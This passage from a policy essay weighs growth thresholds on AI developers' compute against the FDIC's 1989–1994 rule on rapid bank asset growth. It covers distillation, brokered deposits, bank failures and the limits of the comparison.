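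Model reuse and expansion are more serious, because the compute behind the original model may belong to another company. For reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when calculating training compute. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train could then count as 2 × 10^26. They also recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

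The tenfold adjustment would not work well for a whole fleet. If a developer with 100,000 chips used distillation in one small project, multiplying its total by ten would give a meaningless figure of one million. It would be better to supplement a growth threshold with a separate report on the outside models a developer builds on and any large purchases of their outputs. However, developers can also collect outputs without the supplier's consent, and they would be unlikely to report it.

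Distillation may have a large effect on capability. An article on slowing AI in the newsletter ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. That advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. If the lead depends on the logarithm of compute, halving it is equivalent to a fourfold increase in China's compute, since 4 × 4 = 16. A growth threshold of 2 would not detect any of this gain. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on scarce evidence, including distillation experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model.

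ChinaTalk reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges in Chinese distillation campaigns, and attributed roughly 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax. A campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, involved 151 million exchanges. To protect their models from unauthorised distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut data collection by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

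Both results are the companies' own claims, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Even a 90% reduction would leave 15 million exchanges from a campaign as large as Alibaba's, nearly as many as in the whole February disclosure. Stricter identity checks could help, but resellers can conceal the real customer, as they can with rented chips. The companies also have to show paying customers the finished answers and code, which are useful for training even without the reasoning behind them.

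The November rule restricts renting chips to train models for Chinese companies, but it removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A developer that obtained such a model could gain much of the benefit of a large training run without buying or renting more chips. Tests of the developer's own models would be more likely to reveal that gain than records of its purchases, leases or cloud contracts.

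## How bank regulators tried a growth threshold

Banking offers the closest precedent for a threshold that covers growth from any source. In 1989 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, proposed that banks notify it of planned rapid growth "by whatever means". This notice would have replaced a report that banks already had to make if they relied heavily on one source of money, brokered deposits. Instead, the FDIC adopted a version in 1990 that counted only three sources of money, and dropped it in 1994.

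### Why brokered deposits worried regulators

A brokered deposit is money that a middleman places in a bank for other people. A broker can gather savings from across the country and send them to whichever bank pays the highest interest. In the 1980s the FDIC insured deposits up to $100,000, so savers below that limit had little reason to ask whether the bank was sound.

Deposits raised through brokers let a bank grow much faster than its local customers' savings would allow. *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* (2019), the FDIC's review of its rules, reports that Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma grew from $30 million in assets in 1977 to $436 million in 1982, when it failed. That is about 14% a quarter if growth was steady. Much of the growth was in risky loans to small oil and gas producers. Regulators also worried that a bank already in trouble would use brokered deposits to try to "grow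 out" of its problems, and that the money would leave as soon as another bank paid more.

In March 1984 the FDIC tried to limit the insurance on brokered deposits, but a federal court ruled in June that it had no power to do so. The FDIC's *Reporting Requirements on Deposits Placed by Deposit Brokers and Financial Institutions* (1984) instead required a monthly (later quarterly) report from any bank whose brokered deposits, together with insured deposits from other financial institutions, exceeded either its capital and reserves or 5% of its total deposits. The rule was close to a single-channel threshold, and it measured size rather than growth.

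Brokered deposits also had legitimate uses. In May 1989 the FDIC told a House subcommittee that it was running 220 troubled savings institutions with about $100 billion in liabilities, 12% of them brokered deposits (FDIC 1989). These institutions used the money to meet their obligations while the government decided what to do with them. The FDIC therefore wanted to deny brokered deposits to weak institutions only when they would use them to grow. Regulators could not distinguish the two uses from the amount of brokered deposits alone, but they could by measuring growth.

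### The proposal of April 1989

The FDIC proposed the rule in *Forms, Instructions, and Reports* (1989). It explained that several banks had grown very rapidly and developed serious problems, and that some had failed soon afterwards despite satisfactory records before the growth. These banks had raised money through brokered deposits, but also through borrowing, repurchase agreements (short-term loans secured on securities), "money desks" that solicited deposits nationwide, and higher interest rates. The FDIC concluded that it should monitor growth directly instead of concentrating on brokered deposits.

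A bank crossed the threshold if its total assets grew by more than 9% over any three consecutive months. Growth of 9% every three months compounds to 41% in a year. In the compute formula's terms, the window was three months, the factor was 1.09 and there was no floor.

A bank that planned to grow this fast had to notify the FDIC 30 days before doing so. It could send a letter or, once the quarterly report included the question, tick a box there. The notice only had to state the bank's intention, although the FDIC could ask for more. A bank that crossed the threshold without giving notice had to report the growth within seven days. The proposal exempted mergers, customary seasonal changes and the normal growth of new banks in their first year.

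Two days after the proposal appeared, the FDIC described it differently in a letter to the chief executives of all insured banks. The letter, *Rapid Asset Growth* (1989), tied advance notice to "special funding programs" such as brokered deposits, deposits from outside the bank's area and borrowings. Under that description, a bank that grew by other means might not have had to give notice.

The proposed regulation defines a special funding plan as "any effort to rapidly increase the assets of the bank by any means" and gives particular sources only as examples. The seven-day report did not depend on funding. The proposal was therefore a threshold on total growth, and the letter was a loose summary of it.

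In an earlier press release, on 21 March, the FDIC (1989) said banks would have to explain their sources of money, the loans they planned to make and any personal interest their executives had in the plan. Banks would have had to file this notice 21 days before raising the money, but would not have needed approval. The published proposal required 30 days' notice and much less information.

The notice was meant to prompt discussion. The FDIC told the subcommittee it would examine how a bank planned to use the money and work with its managers to prevent imprudent loans. This resembles the use of compute thresholds as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny.

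### From every source to three

The final rule of April 1990 was narrower. It required 30 days' notice only from banks that planned to increase their assets by 7.5% or more in three months through insured brokered deposits, insured deposits from outside their territory, or secured borrowings, alone or combined. The FDIC (1990) explained that the original proposal could have been hard to carry out and could have unnecessarily burdened many small banks and the agency itself. The final rule also dropped the seven-day report.

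| Rule | What it counted | Threshold | When a bank had to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule of 1984 | Brokered deposits and insured deposits from financial institutions | More than capital and reserves, or more than 5% of deposits | Monthly at first, later quarterly |
| Proposal of 1989 | Total assets | Growth of more than 9% in three months | 30 days before planned growth; within seven days of other growth |
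| Final rule of 1990 | Asset growth through three sources | Growth of 7.5% or more in three months | 30 days before planned growth |

The final rule set a lower percentage than the 1989 proposal, but a bank could grow faster without giving notice because the rule counted only growth from certain funding sources. Suppose a bank with $1 billion in assets plans to add $100 million in three months. If it raises $80 million in insured deposits from brokers and $20 million from local savers, only the brokered deposits count, so its counted growth is 8% and it must give notice. If it raises $50 million from each, its counted growth is 5% and it doesn't have to give notice, although its assets still grow by 10%. The 1989 proposal would have required notice in both cases.

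The final rule added the three sources together, so a bank could not avoid notice by raising 5% from brokers and another 5% through secured borrowing. It could still avoid notice by using a source outside the three, just as a developer could use cloud contracts if a rule counted only purchases and leases.

The FDIC could instead have reduced the burden on small banks by exempting those below a minimum size. The rule would still have counted every source for larger banks. But the exemption would have left out some dangerous cases, since Penn Square had only $30 million in assets when it began to grow.

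### Why the FDIC withdrew the rule

The FDIC proposed to rescind the rule on 5 April 1994, exactly five years after publishing the original proposal. According to the FDIC's *Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (1994), the rescission took effect on 7 November and was mainly intended to reduce the regulatory burden on banks.

The rule placed little burden on banks. Henry and Rehm report in *FDIC to scrap 'rapid growth' rule Nov. 7* that the FDIC expected the whole industry to save 1,625 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. Either few banks filed notices or each notice took very little time. Neither the article nor the agenda entry gives the number of notices the FDIC received, or mentions any case in which a notice led the agency to stop a dangerous expansion. The rule's four years in force therefore provide little evidence about whether it worked.

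The FDIC also argued that newer rules dealt with the same risks. By December 1992 regulators had "prompt corrective action", a set of sanctions that become more severe as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do. A second rule, described in American Banker's *Excerpts from FDIC Rule on Brokered Deposits*, let well-capitalised banks take as many brokered deposits as they liked, required adequately capitalised banks to obtain a waiver, and barred undercapitalised banks from taking any.

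These rules respond to growth to some extent. If a bank's capital equals 10% of its assets and its assets grow by 41% without it raising more capital, the ratio falls to 7.1%. But a bank that starts with plenty of capital, or raises more as it grows, may expand very quickly without triggering either rule. The FDIC had made much the same criticism in May 1989, objecting that the brokered-deposit bills then before Congress did not cover excessive growth by healthy banks. The newer rules could limit the damage once a bank weakened, but they did not replace a warning about a bank that still looked strong.

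Without the 1990 rule, the FDIC lost up to about five months of warning. If a bank planned to begin growing on 1 January, the FDIC would have heard about it in early December under the rule. Without the rule, the first regular evidence would have been the bank's report for 31 March, due by the end of April. Supervisors could still calculate growth from those reports, and in 1989 the FDIC was already developing a computer system to do so.

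### Did growth or funding source better predict failure?

The evidence does not settle this, because brokered deposits and fast growth tend to go together. After the financial crisis, Congress directed the FDIC to study brokered deposits. The FDIC's *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices*, a 2024 proposal for stricter rules, summarises that 2011 study. Banks that used more brokered deposits were more likely to fail and cost the insurance fund more when they did. On average, they also grew faster and had more bad loans. The FDIC later updated the analysis with data to the end of 2017.

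A correlation between brokered deposits and bank failure may partly reflect growth. Brokered deposits may also explain part of the link between growth and failure, since a bank may grow fast only because brokers supply the money. To separate the effects, a researcher would have to compare banks that grew equally fast with different funding, and banks with the same funding that grew at different rates.

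The 2024 proposal also reviews the 530 insured institutions that failed between 2007 and 2017, excluding Washington Mutual. It identifies 47 that had held more than 10% of their deposits as brokered deposits, had grown by an average of at least 30% a year over several years, and had each cost the insurance fund more than $100 million. These 47 held 20.9% of the failed institutions' assets but caused 38% of the losses. That is about 33 cents of loss per dollar of assets, compared with 14 cents for the other failed institutions.

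This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The FDIC chose the 47 banks partly because their failures were expensive, so a high loss rate was to be expected. All of them combined rapid growth with brokered deposits, so we can't tell from the comparison which factor mattered more. It also leaves out every bank that grew fast on brokered deposits and survived.

The definition of fast growth still helps to test the old thresholds. Growth of 30% a year is only about 6.8% a quarter, so a bank could have qualified for this group while staying below both the 9% and 7.5% thresholds in every quarter. A three-month threshold is better at detecting a burst of growth than several years of fairly steady expansion, and a growth threshold on compute has the same weakness.

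The proposal describes two of these failures in detail. ANB Financial's deposits rose from $508 million in mid-2005 to $1.8 billion in March 2008, an average of about 12% a quarter, and brokered deposits supplied essentially all of the increase. IndyMac's deposits rose from $7.4 billion in the third quarter of 2005 to $18.9 billion in June 2008, or about 8.9% a quarter. Brokers supplied only about $4.1 billion of IndyMac's $11.5 billion increase, so a regulator who tracked only brokered deposits would have missed nearly two-thirds of it. (The 1989 threshold applied to assets, which need not grow at the same rate as deposits.)

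A simple limit on brokered deposits would still have flagged both banks early. In 2005, about three years before they failed, brokered deposits made up 18.4% of IndyMac's deposits and 50.5% of ANB's, far more than the 5% in the 1984 rule. A growth threshold of 9% would probably have flagged ANB but might well have missed IndyMac.

But the limit that would have flagged IndyMac and ANB would also flag many sound banks. In September 2018, 2,221 of 5,477 insured institutions held brokered deposits, and at the median holder they made up 4.7% of domestic deposits. A 5% threshold would therefore have covered somewhat under half of the holders, perhaps 1,000 banks. According to the FDIC's 2019 review, most institutions that use brokered deposits have done so prudently.

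The FDIC came to use both measures when pricing deposit insurance. Its 2016 proposal for small banks would have charged more for brokered deposits above 10% of assets and also taken growth into account (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). The final rule based small banks' premiums on a statistical model of the probability that a bank would fail within three years. The proposal's use of both measures is indirect evidence that neither made the other redundant.

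The risk from growth also depends on what a bank does with the money. In a study of New England, O'Keefe describes banks that grew rapidly through commercial property lending, acquisitions or both while the regional economy expanded. Many failed after property prices collapsed. A growth rule could have drawn attention to the lending, but the 1990 rule came after much of that expansion, and even the 1989 proposal exempted mergers.

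### When the definition changed

A rule on one funding source depends on how that source is defined. The FDIC (2020) changed its definition of a deposit broker, effective 1 April 2021. In the next quarterly reports, brokered deposits fell by nearly $350 billion, or 31.8%, the largest quarterly drop since the FDIC began collecting the figure in 1983. This implies that the total fell from about $1.1 trillion to about $750 billion.

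Most of this money probably stayed where it was. The FDIC attributed the fall largely to banks reclassifying deposits under the new definition, which covered fewer arrangements. Some banks also misreported. For example, a bank might rely on a third party's claim to an exemption without checking whether it applied. In the FDIC's view, the deposits that were no longer counted carried the same risks as before.

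A change this large can hide real growth. Suppose a bank's brokered deposits, by the old definition, grew by 40% in the same quarter that it reclassified 31.8% of them. The reported amount would fall by about 5% (1.4 × 0.682 ≈ 0.95). Reclassification alone does not change a bank's total assets, so it would not have affected a threshold on their growth.

One exemption resembles channel switching. A company that placed customers' money with only one bank did not count as a deposit broker. Voyager, a cryptocurrency company that failed in 2022, had such an arrangement, so its bank did not have to count the money as brokered. Voyager would have counted as a broker if it had done the same business with two banks. A cloud rule could create a similar gap if it defined a cloud provider as a company that serves several customers, because a data centre with a single tenant would be exempt.

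The FDIC's 2024 proposal would have narrowed these exemptions, so the agency had an interest in stressing the faults of the existing definition. It withdrew the proposal in March 2025. The FDIC's *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* (2026) then made technical corrections to the existing rule, so the definition that caused the fall appears to remain in force.

### Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic

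Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Its growth averaged about 15% a quarter, well above the threshold the FDIC proposed in 1989. Most of the deposits came from technology companies and their investors, and most of that money was above the $250,000 the FDIC now insures per depositor.

The 1990 rule would probably have missed this growth because it counted only insured deposits. A report on brokered deposits would have missed most of it too. The 1989 proposal would have covered it, though perhaps through the seven-day report rather than the advance notice, which applied to an "effort" to grow. A bank may make no special effort when its customers suddenly raise large sums and deposit them. The seven-day report suited this case best, but the FDIC had dropped it from the final rule.

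But supervisors could tell that Silicon Valley Bank was growing without a special notice, because it filed regular reports and examiners had access to its internal records. The Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023 concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it quickly fix the problems they did find.

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo also finds that supervision fell far short at Silicon Valley Bank, although the bank had mostly complied with regulations before its rapid decline. He argues that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so it is hard to say when they should step in. Detailed procedures may even discourage the judgment that supervision requires. A growth threshold would have set a clear date for intervention, but someone would still have had to decide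 what the bank must do.

First Republic Bank, which failed soon afterwards, got some of its deposits from "sweep" accounts, which automatically move idle cash from customers' investment accounts into a bank. The 2020 definition exempted sweeps from a bank's own affiliates, on the theory that this money was less likely to leave. In the first quarter of 2023, First Republic's affiliated sweep deposits that were not fully insured fell from $8.3 billion to $1.1 billion, while its fully insured sweeps from unaffiliated companies rose from $7.3 billion to $8.7 billion. Insurance seems to have mattered more than affiliation, so a rule that relied on the exemption would have treated the less stable money as safer.

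### How far the comparison with AI holds

Total growth is easier to measure at a bank than at an AI developer. A bank's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' capital, so money from any source is counted in total assets. The FDIC could write "by any means" into a regulation using a number that every bank already calculated. AI developers have no such number for compute, because the chips they rent are usually on a cloud company's balance sheet.

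Banks also file a standard quarterly report, the Call Report. The FDIC's *Forms, Instructions and Reports* (1997) says that it includes a balance sheet, an income statement and supporting schedules, and that most banks had to file it within 30 days. Since the early 1990s the report has had to take account of all assets and liabilities, including commitments that may never become due. No AI developer files an equivalent report on compute. A regulator would first have to create one and check it against reports from cloud providers and chip sellers.

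The FDIC's existing powers made its 1989 proposal easier to adopt and enforce. The agency based the proposal on its authority over insured banks and its duty to protect the fund that repays depositors. Tarullo describes the penalties that US banking agencies have gained since the 1960s, including orders to stop unsafe practices, fines and the removal of bank officials. A bank that ignored a request for information therefore risked serious penalties. No US agency has comparable authority over AI developers, and they don't need anything like deposit insurance to train a model.

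Some of the FDIC's difficulties would be smaller for AI. Its proposal covered thousands of banks, many of them small, and it cited the burden on those banks as one reason for narrowing the rule. Only a few developers control very large amounts of compute, and a floor would exempt the rest. Advance notice also suits compute better than deposits, because customers can deposit money without being asked, while a developer has to order chips or sign a contract, usually months before the capacity is ready.

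The reasons for withdrawing the bank rule do not apply to AI developers either. The FDIC could give up advance notice because it still received quarterly reports, and because regulators could restrict a bank as its capital fell. Regulators have no regular count of AI developers' compute, and no agreed measure like a capital ratio that would trigger restrictions later, so they would learn much more from a growth notice than the FDIC did.

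The numbers used for banks cannot be applied to AI compute. Growth of 9% in three months was unusual enough at a bank to justify a question, whereas some leading AI developers roughly double their compute in six months. The reason for concern also differs. A bank that grows too fast may make loans it has not properly checked, and those loans are most of the danger, but the amount of compute a developer adds does not show how careful it has been.

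The largest difference is that bank regulators can learn from past failures. Tarullo points out that even they cannot measure the risk of failure directly, so they regulate substitutes such as capital. Compute would also be a substitute. But a bank failure has a date and a cost, and the FDIC could compare hundreds of failures with the banks' earlier growth and funding. No similar record links serious harm from AI to earlier growth in a developer's compute. A regulator could check whether a compute threshold detected expansion, but not yet whether the developers it flagged were more dangerous than the others.
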